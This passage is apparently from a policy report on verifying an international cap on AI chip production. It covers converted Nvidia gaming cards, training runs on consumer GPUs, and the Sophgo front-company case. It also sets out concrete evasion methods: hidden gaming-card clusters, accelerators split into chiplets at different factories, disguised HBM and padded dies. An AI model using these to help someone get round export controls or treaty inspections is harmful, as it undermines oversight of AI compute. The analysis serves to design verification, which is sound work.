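TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) summarises a Financial Times report of 10 January 2024 that factories and workshops were taking apart thousands of Nvidia gaming cards a month, mainly for listed companies and small AI labs. One plant manager said workers there had processed more than 4,000 cards in December 2023. The November figure was about 1,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The combined 16-bit training rate of 4,000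 RTX 4090s equals that of about 670 H100s.

These figures come from one manager at one plant during a rush that followed new export controls, so they don't show how large the whole trade was. AI Business reported that Nvidia told the newspaper that dismantling gaming cards "is not a viable way to create data center compute clusters for AI", and an analyst called the practice desperate.

The conversion of gaming cards into server cards continued and became more automated. In 2025 a video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed a production line converting RTX 5090 cards. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes robotic arms removing the processors and other machines placing them on two-slot server boards. The video also showed shelves full of the cards, although the US government already restricted their export to China.

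By about January 2026, sellers on the shopping site Taobao were offering converted cards in several price classes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s Blackwell gaming GPUs go through blower-style transformation* lists an RTX 5090 at about $4,156, an RTX 5080 at $1,288 and an RTX 5060 Ti at $573. The converted 5060 Ti cost only about $100 more than the ordinary gaming version, which suggests that the conversion is cheap.

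Some workshops also add memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* describes an RTX 5090 with four times its original memory, priced at about $13,200, and Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s RTX 5080 Is Now Being Sold in a “Chunky” 32GB VRAM* reports an RTX 5080 with twice its original memory. A 128 GB card has more memory than an H100, which has 80 GB, although the standard RTX 5090 has only about half the H100's memory bandwidth. Memory size is a poor way to tell permitted cards from accelerators because anyone with the right equipment can change it after the sale.

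### Measured training runs

Nvidia's remark about viability is partly testable because researchers have published training results for gaming cards. Most of these results include utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves.

*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison with data-centre chips. The researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama model with 7, 13 and 34 billion weights on 64 RTX 4090s, and compared the results with 32 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips. Each gaming card has only 24 GB of memory, far too little for such a model, so they divided the model's layers among the cards, each processing a few layers and passing its results on. The researchers also cut each training text into slices, which reduced the intermediate results a card had to store at any one time.

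With the 13-billion-weight model, the gaming cards took 5.9 seconds per training step and the A100s took 6.1 seconds, so two RTX 4090s did roughly the work of one A100. A server with eight RTX 4090s cost $30,000 and one with eight A100s cost $150,000. From these figures, Sun and colleagues calculate that the gaming cards gave 2.5 times as much training per dollar. They ran about 100 steps per test, enough to measure speed but far short of a complete training run.

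The researchers reported 35% utilisation, which they calculated by dividing each card's 116 trillion operations per second by a peak of 330 trillion. That peak applies to 16-bit sums, but they used 32-bit sums, for which the peak is 165 trillion. Against the lower peak, utilisation was 70%.

*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) compares two products with the same die, the RTX 4090 gaming card and the L40S data-centre card. Schultheis and Alistarh wrote training software for single machines and ran it on four of each card. With a 32-billion-weight model, the gaming cards processed 3,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and the data-centre cards 4,200. With models of 7 and 14 billion weights, the gaming cards reached nearly 80% of the L40S's speed. Utilisation was 51% on the gaming cards and 29% on the L40S cards, which apparently slowed down because of heat or power limits. Overall,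 the gaming cards were about a fifth slower, despite having half the memory and no direct transfers between cards.

Smaller gaming cards can also train models. With the same software, one 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 70% utilisation, although it was only a third as fast as an RTX 4090.

Luo and colleagues went further and trained a model with 2 billion weights from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 RTX 5090s for ten days and 96 for another seven. It scored higher on average than Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and came close to its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The run needed about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, by a standard estimate based on the size of the model and its training data. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so this university project would have needed approval.

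The final run cost about $6,900 in GPU time, excluding data preparation, failed experiments and staff. Luo and colleagues estimate that the RTX 5090 delivers 2.7 times as much computation per dollar as an H200, but they compare the cost of owning their cards for five years with the price of renting an H200. Rental prices include the provider's profit and idle time, so the real advantage is probably smaller. The 2.7 estimate is still close to the factor of 2.5 that Sun and colleagues found using purchase prices for both.

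Several projects extend the range of training done on consumer cards. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an image generator trained on one RTX 4090 in 149 hours for $49. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes retraining existing models with up to 32 billion weights on eight RTX 4090s, with the server's main memory holding what doesn't fit on the cards. *MegaTrain* (2026) takes this approach further, with a 14-billion-weight model on a single RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. The card performed 30 trillion operations a second, which is far too slow to train such a model from scratch, but it could adapt an existing one.

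A data-centre chip can outperform a gaming card even at lower utilisation. The run in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reached only 21% utilisation on Nvidia's B300, a recent data-centre chip, but that is about 470 trillion operations a second per chip, twice what an RTX 5090 achieved in the run by Luo and colleagues. High utilisation is easier to reach on a slower chip because data doesn't have to arrive as fast.

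Nvidia's claim therefore looks wrong for clusters of up to about a hundred cards. None of these projects tested thousands of cards together, the scale at which a production cap would matter most.

### Ten thousand RTX 4090s

The limit on training in MIRI's draft, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, gives a concrete target. Suppose someone collects 10,000 RTX 4090s, each with a peak of 165 trillion operations a second, and achieves 35% utilisation:

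10,000 × 165 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.35 ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 1.7 million seconds ≈ 20 days

If each card kept up the 116 trillion operations a second that Sun and colleagues measured, the run would take ten days. The 20-day estimate therefore assumes each card loses half that speed when the cluster grows from 64 cards to 10,000. Some loss is certain. Luo and colleagues saw the rate per card fall by 19% when they increased the number of cards from 24 to 96.

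A cluster of H100s with the same combined peak performance would be much smaller. The comparison below uses specifications and rough card prices from Schultheis and Alistarh.

| | 10,000 RTX 4090s | 1,670 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 240 TB | 134 TB |
| Link speed per card | 64 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Power for the cards alone | 4.5 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Price of the cards | $20 million | $50 million |
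| Wafers needed, before defects | about 110 | about 28 |

Memory would not prevent RTX 4090s from completing a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is enough to train a model with 34 billion weights on about 4.9 trillion tokens. Sun and colleagues fitted a model of that size onto these cards by spreading each copy over 16 of them. The weights and the data for updating them took up about 15 GB per card, leaving around 5 GB for intermediate results. A model with a trillion weights would be harder to fit, since its weights and update data alone would fill about 170 cards per copy.

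Networking is the tighter limit. With 16 cards per copy, the cluster holds 625 copies of the model, which must combine their updates after every step. Each eight-card server would send about 68 gigabytes per step. This takes more than five seconds over the network Sun and colleagues used, which gives each server 100 gigabits per second. The arithmetic takes only about 1.5 seconds if each step covers about 4 million tokens, as in Llama 2's training. The cards would therefore be idle most of the time, and the run would take two to three months.

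A better network mostly solves this. Luo and colleagues used one with four times the capacity, and a larger cluster could also process more text per step. With 17 million tokens per step, the arithmetic would take about six seconds and the exchange 1.4 seconds at the network's nominal speed. Luo and colleagues achieved less than half the nominal speed in their tests, so the exchange might take over three seconds. The cards can do part of it while they compute, however. Twenty days is then plausible, though nobody has published a demonstration at this scale.

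Sun and colleagues cite a failure about every 12 hours in a cluster of a thousand A100s. At the same rate per card, a cluster of 10,000 cards would have one every 72 minutes. If each failure stopped work for five minutes, the cluster would lose about 7% of its time. Gaming cards may well fail more often, since their makers don't design them for months of continuous use.

The cards alone would draw 4.5 megawatts, as much as 6,400 H100s. The owner would have to hide a site that draws as much power as a fairly large AI data centre but does only as much computation as a small one. Running the cards for 20 days would use about 2.2 gigawatt-hours, which is affordable at about $220,000, assuming Sun and colleagues' price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour. For comparison, *Apertus* (2025) estimates 5 gigawatt-hours for a Swiss training run of 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 4,096 data-centre chips,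 or roughly 0.7 gigawatt-hours per 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Gaming cards are a practical way to cheat if the treaty limits training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take the same cluster five and a half years, so the owner would need hundreds of thousands of cards to finish in a useful time. Gaming cards would therefore be less of a concern under a treaty that tried to prevent only the very largest training runs.

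A foundry could make the 10,000 dies from about 110 wafers, or perhaps 150 after defects, which is an ordinary order for a popular gaming card in a factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month. At the pace of December 2023, the single plant in the Financial Times report would have converted the cards in two and a half months.

### Restrictions on the product

Nvidia has tried several ways, with little success, to make gaming cards less useful for purposes other than games, sometimes to comply with export rules and sometimes to protect its other products.

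Slowed variants are the most common approach. The RTX 4090D, which replaced the RTX 4090 in China, has fewer working blocks. The plant manager in the Financial Times report thought the slower card might not suit language-model training. But Tech Critter's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB Dumped by Chinese Data Centers* cites DigiTimes findings which suggest that Chinese AI data centres later held large stocks of 4090Ds with double the normal memory. Some owners were reselling the cards because this paid better than renting them out.

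For the next generation, Nvidia left all of the gaming card's blocks enabled and reduced only its AI performance. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* gives an AI rating of 2,375 for the Chinese RTX 5090D and 3,352 for the standard card, which puts the Chinese card's TPP just under 4,800. Before the launch, a forum user reported that the card slowed down when it detected AI work, mining or several cards in one machine. AleksandarK reports in *Chinese Firms Equip GeForce RTX 5090D with Blower-Type Coolers for AI Workstations* that small AI labs were soon using 5090Ds on server-style boards despite any such locks.

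After the US government restricted the 5090D as well, Nvidia reportedly planned a version that limited memory instead. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 DD teased, more than a handful* describes a card with the full number of cores but 24 GB of memory and a narrower memory bus, which would reduce bandwidth by a quarter. By early 2026, workshops were converting a reduced-memory version too.

Restricted variants do very little to help a production cap, because the factory still makes the complete die. A government that controls its country's chip designers could also order dies without the restrictions.

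Nvidia's mining limiter is the clearest test of whether a company can forbid one use of a general-purpose chip. In 2021 Ethereum miners were buying graphics cards in bulk and gamers were struggling to find them, so Nvidia added a limiter to new gaming cards that was meant to halve their mining speed without affecting games. By mid-2022 miners were getting full speed from the limited cards, even though Nvidia designed the hardware, wrote the software and had a strong commercial interest in success. Mining is also a much narrower and more recognisable task than AI training. Modern games use neural networks to sharpen images, so a limiter for AI would have to distinguish between two uses of the same circuits.

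Software limits on communication between cards look weak against a capable user, at least in small clusters. Luo and colleagues lifted Nvidia's limits on their own servers, which nearly doubled the speed at which eight cards could combine their results. They note that their training method also works with the limits in place, though exchanges between servers are slower. Schultheis and Alistarh left the limits in place and reorganised the work so that sending data through main memory caused little slowdown.

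Leaving the fast links out of the silicon works better. Owners cannot restore them, and their absence is the main reason the 10,000-card cluster needs such careful planning. But the cards still need some connection to the PC, and the ordinary slot is already fast enough for the methods described above. Slower slots would hurt training and, to some degree, games.

Licence terms are the weakest restriction on a government, though they affect companies that fear a lawsuit. Luo and colleagues attribute the lack of public RTX 5090 rentals to Nvidia's terms, but they say some private providers offered prices similar to their own costs.

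### Counting gaming GPUs against the cap

Since none of these restrictions reliably separates games from AI, the parties could count powerful gaming dies as accelerators. MIRI's draft partly does this, because its definition of AI chips may include hardware that was not designed for AI but can be repurposed for it. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their rules depend on a cluster's total capacity instead. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s has to be in a declared and monitored facility.

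For gaming cards, the size of that allowance depends on the measure. The draft defines an H100 both by its 16-bit speed and by its TPP, which agree for the H100 itself. An RTX 4090 equals about a sixth of an H100 at the 16-bit rate it reaches in training, but a third by TPP, because TPP counts the faster mode with short sums. The threshold is therefore 96 cards by 16-bit training speed and 48 by TPP. The draft also limits a cluster's total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB, which 54 standard RTX 4090s exceed, as do 27 whose memory a workshop has doubled. This limit is sensible because any memory the owner adds counts toward it.

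The draft is less strict about sales. Parties have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more computing power than one H100, and a single gaming card falls well below this. The rule could still catch purchases like the pallets in the 2023 photographs, since six RTX 4090s slightly exceed one H100 even by the slower measure. A buyer could avoid the rule by making many small purchases, which would be slow and expensive for 10,000 cards but not impossible for a government.

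The cluster rule also applies too late in the supply chain to enforce a production cap, because inspectors would have to find the cards after they had passed through distributors and shops. To avoid this, the parties would have to count each die against the cap when the factory makes it, whatever the product label. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would then use up part of a country's allowance, so the country would gain nothing by converting them.

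The cap would have to be high enough to accommodate the gaming market. A million RTX 5090s have about the same 16-bit training rate as 210,000 H100s. If the parties raised the cap by that amount, a country could stop making gaming cards and use the extra allowance for AI accelerators, which need only about a quarter as much silicon for the same arithmetic. A separate quota for gaming dies would prevent this. The country could still divert the gaming cards to training, but they have slow links, high power use and limited memory.

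The parties could also exclude the most powerful gaming dies from the exemption. The RTX 5080 uses a smaller die than the RTX 5090 and has about half its training rate, so a cheat would need about twice as many cards and a larger network. The exclusion would affect relatively few gamers, because most don't buy the most expensive card. It would inconvenience a determined government but not stop it, given how well even an RTX 5060 Ti performed on its own. Combined with a quota and monitoring of bulk sales, it is probably still the most practical arrangement, and it doesn't depend on a software lock.

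### Consoles, laptops and phones

In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory completed a supercomputer that used more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles as cheap computing hardware. Today's consoles have far more AI capability, but their processors and memory are soldered to one board, their network connections are modest, and they can run only software the maker approves. A government that controlled the console maker could avoid these limits by ordering the same dies on server boards, so a large console order deserves the same scrutiny as a large order for gaming cards.

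Laptop and desktop GPUs with the same product name can contain different dies. According to the specifications in HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, the laptop RTX 5090 contains the smaller GB203 die, which Nvidia also uses in the desktop RTX 5080, and has fewer than half the cores of the desktop RTX 5090. Declarations would therefore need to list the die.

Small desktop computers with large shared memory are a more recent option for training. Schultheis and Alistarh tested Nvidia's DGX Spark, which has 128 GB of memory shared between its processor and GPU. It trained a 7-billion-weight model at 2,400 tokens a second, compared with 4,300 for one RTX 4090. Its memory, which is slower than a mid-range gaming card's, limited its speed. Phones are a much weaker option because their memory is slower still and they have to exchange results over a wireless or USB connection. Someone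 who controlled a phone-chip factory would gain far more by making accelerators and declaring them as phone chips than by collecting the phones.

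## Processors split into chiplets made in different factories

An accelerator die is hard to pass off as a phone processor partly because it is so large. The H100's die measures 814 mm², while phone processors are usually closer to 100 mm². A designer can avoid this problem by dividing the accelerator into several smaller dies, which a packaging house joins into one processor. If different factories make the dies, each can correctly report the size and number of its dies without anyone there knowing what the finished processor does.

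### Chiplets and similar dies

A chiplet is a die made to be part of a multi-die processor. Most chiplets can't work alone because they depend on a neighbouring die for something essential, such as the connection to the circuit board. A small complete chip, like the 247 mm² chip described earlier, has its own package and exchanges data with other chips over a circuit board or a network. Those connections are much slower than the ones inside a package, so a group of small complete chips loses performance that chiplets largely keep.

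Companies also sell large dies with some units switched off, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090D. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a chip's TPP can change between the factory and the end of packaging. Each die in a multi-die package has a lower TPP than the finished processor, while the die in a single-die package may have a higher TPP than the product, because makers often cut performance during testing and packaging. An inspector who measures dies at the factory would therefore overestimate the TPP of a 4090D and underestimate that of a processor built from chiplets.

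### How a package joins the dies

Lithography machines can print a die of at most about 850 mm², according to the research group Epoch AI. To build a larger processor, companies place several dies side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. HBM stacks sit on the same interposer because thousands of tiny wires must connect them to the logic dies. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre processors combine two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks.

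A processor package can combine compute dies, which do the arithmetic, with input-output (I/O) dies, which carry data to and from the rest of the computer. I/O circuits gain little from the newest manufacturing processes, so designers often order the I/O dies from an older, cheaper production line.

Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished processor ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before it ships. An inspector at the foundry therefore sees a compute die roughly two months before anyone attaches memory or other dies to it. A threshold applied to each die can miss a finished processor that exceeds it several times over.

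### Huawei's Ascend 910 family

Huawei's Ascend 910, an AI accelerator from 2019, has eight pieces in its package. TSMC made the 456 mm² compute die on one of its 7-nanometre production lines. The chip-analysis company TechInsights measures the I/O die at 168 mm² and thinks Huawei probably used an older 12- or 16-nanometre process for it. ServeTheHome lists four HBM stacks and two 110 mm² dummy dies, included only for mechanical stability. According to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, Huawei gave the total silicon area as 1,228 mm², which leaves about 96 mm² for each HBM stack.

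The I/O die does none of the AI arithmetic, so no performance test would flag it, yet the accelerator could not work without it. Dummy dies also make inspection slightly harder, because an inspector who counted every piece of silicon would overestimate the processor, and a cheat could list a working compute die as a dummy until someone imaged it.

| Processor | Compute dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|
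| Ascend 910 | One of 456 mm² | Four HBM stacks |
| Ascend 910B | One of 666 mm² | HBM |
| Ascend 910C | Two of about 665 mm² | Twice the 910B's HBM capacity |
| Ascend 950PR | Two of about 400 mm² | Probably similar to laptop memory |
| Ascend 950DT | Two of about 400 mm² | HBM |

*Huawei Ascend 910* (xpu.pub, 2025) describes the 910C as essentially two 910Bs in one package. Its compute dies have a combined area of about 1,330 mm², far more than anyone could print as a single die. A chiplet can also be partly disabled. A CSET analysis found that Huawei enabled fewer AI cores in the 910B than in the 910, probably because of manufacturing defects or limited capacity at SMIC, China's leading foundry.

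The 910C's parts came from several companies. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several samples and concluded TSMC had made the compute dies. The samples also contained parts from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, and the memory was an older type of HBM. None of these suppliers had made a complete accelerator.

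This is only partial evidence for splitting as a disguise, though. Each of the 910C's compute dies was large and had obvious signs of its purpose, and Huawei already sold a processor that used just one of them. The Ascend 950 is a closer example. Epoch AI gives its speed as one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 8,000, well above the main US threshold of 4,800. Each of its two dies has a TPP of only 4,000. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for a commercial reason, since a large die is more likely to contain a defect.

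### Sixty billion transistors in four dies

Suppose a design house wants an accelerator with 60 billion transistors and orders it as four dies of 15 billion, two from each of two factories. Factory A declares its dies as security camera processors, and factory B declares its dies as network equipment chips. The figures below assume that the accelerator has the same transistor density and performance per transistor as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

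| | One die | One factory's two dies | Finished processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Logic area (mm²) | 153 | 305 | 611 |
| TPP | 2,969 | 5,937 | 11,874 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |

The finished processor has three quarters of the H100's arithmetic performance. One die has about as many transistors as the processor in a 2022 iPhone. Two dies from the same factory would already exceed a TPP of 4,800, but the staff would recognize this only if they knew that the customer planned to use them together.

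Splitting the processor can also save silicon. In a common simple model of manufacturing, with one random defect per 10 square centimetres, 86% of the small dies would work, compared with 54% of the full 611 mm² dies. Making 10,000 processors would take about 57 wafers at each factory, or 114 in total, compared with about 207 for the single-die version. The real saving would be smaller, because makers can often sell a large die with its damaged part switched off, and the connections between chiplets take up some area.

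The 57 wafers are about half a percent of the output of a factory that processes 10,000 a month. Using two factories adds some work for the cheat. If the factories use different manufacturing processes, engineers have to produce a separate layout for each one and make sure the dies run together reliably. Two plants of the same company may share a process, which avoids most of this work.

Lowering the threshold for each die would not help for long. At a limit of 1,600 TPP, the designer could use eight dies of 1,484 TPP each. The number of dies has a practical limit, because more dies need more area for connections and create more chances of a failure during assembly, but packages are getting larger. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to increase its maximum package size from 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

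### The US response to splitting

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave an example of such a scheme, in which a customer orders a die just below the US warning level of 50 billion transistors, then has a packaging house build it into a controlled product. The bureau named no actual case, but it called the wider risk of customers misstating what their chips can do "not hypothetical".

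The bureau thought the problem was greatest where the foundry has no control over packaging. It also noted that contracts might forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and that judging a chip's performance from the file can be difficult anyway. It therefore preferred to rely on the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry and packaging house can work out together. Under US law, that count is now the total for all the advanced logic dies in the package.

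The bureau had already tried to deal with splitting in October 2023, when its rule in the Federal Register introduced performance density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

The measure works because dividing a processor into equal dies does not change its density. If a processor with performance P and area A is split into n equal dies, each has a density of (P/n) ÷ (A/n) = P/A. Each die in the example has a density of 19.4, so the US rule would cover it as a data-centre chip even though its TPP is below 4,800. With eight dies, the test no longer works at the factory because each die falls below the minimum TPP of 1,600 at which it applies. The test also fails if the customer convincingly presents the die as a camera chip, because chips that are not for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800.

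CSET explains that exporters have had to calculate performance at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, since the original US rule of October 2022. Putting four weak dies in one package therefore never avoided the controls on the finished product. The newer performance density threshold mainly deals with small chips that buyers purchase separately and combine themselves. DIGITIMES (2023) therefore seems slightly off in describing that threshold as aimed at chiplets, which Chinese companies were eager to develop.

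A designer can also use chiplets to lower a processor's density, because the formula counts the area of every logic die with three-dimensional transistors. The original Ascend 910 has a TPP of 4,096 at Huawei's claimed speed. Its compute die alone has a density of 9.0, but if the I/O die also uses such transistors, as 12- and 16-nanometre dies normally do, the package's density is 6.6. Adding about 70 mm² of nearly empty logic would bring it below 5.92 and into the less strictly controlled category. Taking the processor outside the US thresholds altogether would require about 1,900 mm² of padding, more than four times the area of the compute die. The parties to a treaty could prevent this by counting only the area of dies that do AI arithmetic.

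### Counting at the package

The direct remedy is to apply the capability test to the finished package. An inspector at the packaging plant would add up the performance of all the dies, so the processor in the example would be counted at its full TPP of 11,874 no matter how many factories made its dies.

The check depends on the dies arriving at a packaging house that inspectors can enter. All the wafers for the 10,000 processors weigh about 15 kilograms and would fit into five standard carriers. Their owner has about two months to divert them. A government that controls both the foundry and a secret packaging line could send the wafers to that line and tell inspectors that the dies went into camera modules.

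Inspectors would therefore need to match the dies leaving each factory with those arriving at declared packaging houses, allowing for defects, and count any that never arrived as missing. They would also need to do this for permitted products, which means tracking a very large number of ordinary chips to find a few disguised accelerator dies.

### Memory and packaging as checkpoints

Inspectors could instead monitor high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which accelerators need and most other products don't. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's most advanced logic production in 2025, but over 90% of its HBM by value and over 90% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity.

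HBM is also the most expensive part of the processor. By the end of 2025 it made up 63% of spending on components for these four companies' AI chips, compared with about 13 to 14% for logic dies, according to Epoch AI. A large illicit programme would have to buy a lot of HBM, which only a few companies make.

Huawei's experience suggests that restricting HBM limits production. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identify HBM as the bottleneck for Ascend chips. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion and estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output of computing power could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

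The same case shows three ways around the restriction:

- **Stockpiles.** SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the HBM that Huawei obtained before the US ban at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. If the 10,000 processors in the example used four stacks each, they would need 0.3% of that.
- **Disguised memory.** The US ban covers separate HBM stacks, but it exempts packages that combine HBM with logic and serve mainly as processors. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's HBM continued to reach China in packages with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die beside it. A treaty would need to count HBM inside other products as well.
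- **Other memory.** Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR uses memory similar to that in laptops, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. The 950PR has 1,600 GB/s of bandwidth, compared with 4,000 for the 950DT, which has the same compute dies. Epoch AI expects 950PRs to make up 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend processors that Huawei produces in 2026.

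The last method is probably the most serious, because it works indefinitely and leaves arithmetic performance intact. It reduces bandwidth, which makes the processor slower at producing text, but Huawei evidently considers the processor worth selling.

Packaging is harder to avoid, since even a processor without HBM needs fast connections between its compute dies. Epoch AI notes that conventional packaging can't provide connections as dense as modern AI chips require. But Intel is trying to win customers with alternatives to TSMC's method (Counterpoint Research, *The $Trillion Bottleneck*, 2026), so a treaty would have to cover packaging equipment and methods in general.

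Capacity figures alone would not reveal a small programme. If about 35 packages fit on an interposer wafer, 10,000 processors need roughly 290 wafers. Epoch AI estimates the capacity available for 2025's chips at around 600,000 wafers, so the programme would use about 0.05% of it, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Inspectors would need the records of each packaging line and a way to confirm them on site.

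### Interfaces on the die

A chiplet needs circuits for exchanging data with its neighbours, and these are visible in its layout. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes photographs of the original Ascend 910's compute die that a chip enthusiast published. The photographs show four HBM interfaces and five interfaces to other dies. An inspector who found such interfaces on a supposed camera processor could reasonably want to see the other dies.

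This check works at the foundry and requires only one die. It can also test the customer's account of the product. A die with no connection of its own to a circuit board can't be the complete product that the customer described. If the die has an interface along one edge that the declared product doesn't use, the customer should be able to explain why it is there.

Apple's M1 Max is a harmless example of a die with such an unexplained edge. When Apple launched this laptop processor in October 2021, with 57 billion transistors, its published picture of the die left out a strip along one side. In March 2022 it announced the M1 Ultra, which joins two M1 Max dies through an interface in that strip. Until then, Apple's description of the M1 Max had not revealed that this complete chip could also be used as half of a larger one.

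The interfaces show that a die can connect to other dies, but they don't identify those dies or prove how many will be packaged together. A cautious rule would be to assume that the buyer will build the largest processor the interfaces allow, unless inspectors have examined the package and confirmed otherwise. In the example, each 15-billion-transistor die would then count as a quarter of an accelerator from the start.

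### Pooling the declarations

The declarations from factory A and factory B could each look unremarkable, and the connection would appear only when someone compared them. The two dies would have matching interfaces, be made in similar quantities and probably go to the same packaging house. A treaty body that received both declarations could look for such pairs if factories had to list each die's interfaces, the dies it is meant to be packaged with and where the packaging is done.

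The nearest existing arrangement is a 2025 US rule that requires foundries to send the Bureau of Industry and Security quarterly reports on advanced chips they make for certain design houses. The reports include the designer, the product name and the quantity sold. The bureau chose to collect this from foundries because few companies can make such chips, while many design and package them. But the rule doesn't require foundries to list the other dies in the package, so officials would have to use other information to work out which dies are packaged together.

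Pooling the factories' declarations would help most when a customer has deceived two honest factories. The customer could respond by ordering through two apparently unrelated design houses and shipping to different addresses, but the dies would still have to fit together physically. If the factories are complicit, they can invent accompanying dies and destinations, so comparing their declarations is useful only if inspectors check samples against the declared designs. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because competing foundries would have to give one organisation details of their customers' unreleased products.

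### Ordinary processors with the same parts

Many ordinary processors are made from chiplets too. AMD has built its main server processors from small compute dies and a separate I/O die since 2019, and it uses the same compute dies in many desktop PCs. Intel has joined several dies in its main laptop processors since late 2023. Chip companies also share an open standard, UCIe, for die-to-die interfaces. Treating every such interface as suspicious would flag a large part of the PC and server market.

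Epoch AI estimates that four AI chip designers use over 90% of both advanced packaging and HBM. If so, inspectors who concentrate on those two inputs should disturb few makers of ordinary processors, because most server and desktop chiplets use cheaper packaging and no HBM. But the estimate describes current products, and the Ascend 950PR suggests that an accelerator can also do without HBM.

A die-to-die interface should only prompt a closer look. Most of an ordinary server compute die consists of general-purpose cores and their cache, and it has far less matrix-multiplication capacity than an accelerator die of the same size, so joining a dozen of them would make a good server processor but a poor accelerator. An inspector who finds an interface can therefore check what the die computes before deciding whether the dies it connects to matter. An honest company can also point to a finished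 product on sale that uses the declared dies in about the declared quantities.

Graphics chiplets remain difficult because a company could design one die that works alone in a gaming card and in groups of four in a data-centre processor. It could sell plenty of gaming cards and send a small share of the dies to a different packaging line. The die would have many matrix units in both products, and its interfaces would have a legitimate explanation. The parties would have to count every such die against the quota for gaming dies, or follow each wafer until its dies were packaged.

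## Chips ordered through a front company

When dies leave a foundry unpackaged, the foundry must rely on its customer to say what they will become. The customer may lie about that and about its own identity. In the best-documented case, a Chinese design company called Sophgo ordered AI dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Matching dies turned up inside processors from Huawei, which US rules barred TSMC from supplying.

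### Fronts, resellers and design-service firms

A shell design house orders chips for a hidden customer. It tells the foundry that the product is its own and that it will sell the chips itself, which its managers know is false. The company may be little more than a registered address, or it may have engineers and real products and place only some of its orders for someone else.

An honest design house can look much like a shell design house to a foundry if one of its customers resells its chips. Suppose a company designs a camera chip and sells 100,000 units to a distributor, who resells them to a banned buyer. The company has told the foundry the truth. The banned buyer gets a chip that was made for the open market and also appears in other firms' cameras, whereas the hidden customer of a shell design house gets a chip built to its own design and probably takes all of them.

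A design-service firm does part of the design work for other companies, such as turning a circuit diagram into a layout that the foundry can print. It often places the foundry order as well. Smaller design houses depend on such firms, so using one is not suspicious in itself. But if the firm withholds its client's name, the foundry can't tell whether the firm is protecting a trade secret, has believed a client's lie or is part of the scheme.

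To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know who designed the original circuits, who paid for the masks and who received the dies, none of which is recorded in a company register.

### The Sophgo case

TSMC made Huawei's Ascend processors until September 2020, when US restrictions cut Huawei off. Sophgo started that year as a spin-off from Bitmain, a Chinese maker of Bitcoin-mining chips. It had more than ten research sites in China and operations in Singapore and the United States, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. Its products included AI chips for tasks such as video analysis.

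In a letter to the Commerce Department, the US House Select Committee on China (2026) dates the Huawei dies to 2023 and 2024. Nobody outside the companies seems to have noticed them until TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B in the autumn of 2024. According to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, TechInsights traced the main compute die to N7HPC, a variant of TSMC's 7-nanometre process for high clock speeds.

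TSMC learned on 11 October 2024 that chips made for one of its customers had ended up with Huawei. An unnamed Taiwanese official said in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) that TSMC stopped shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. Later that month, the press identified the customer as Sophgo. Sophgo denied ever having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

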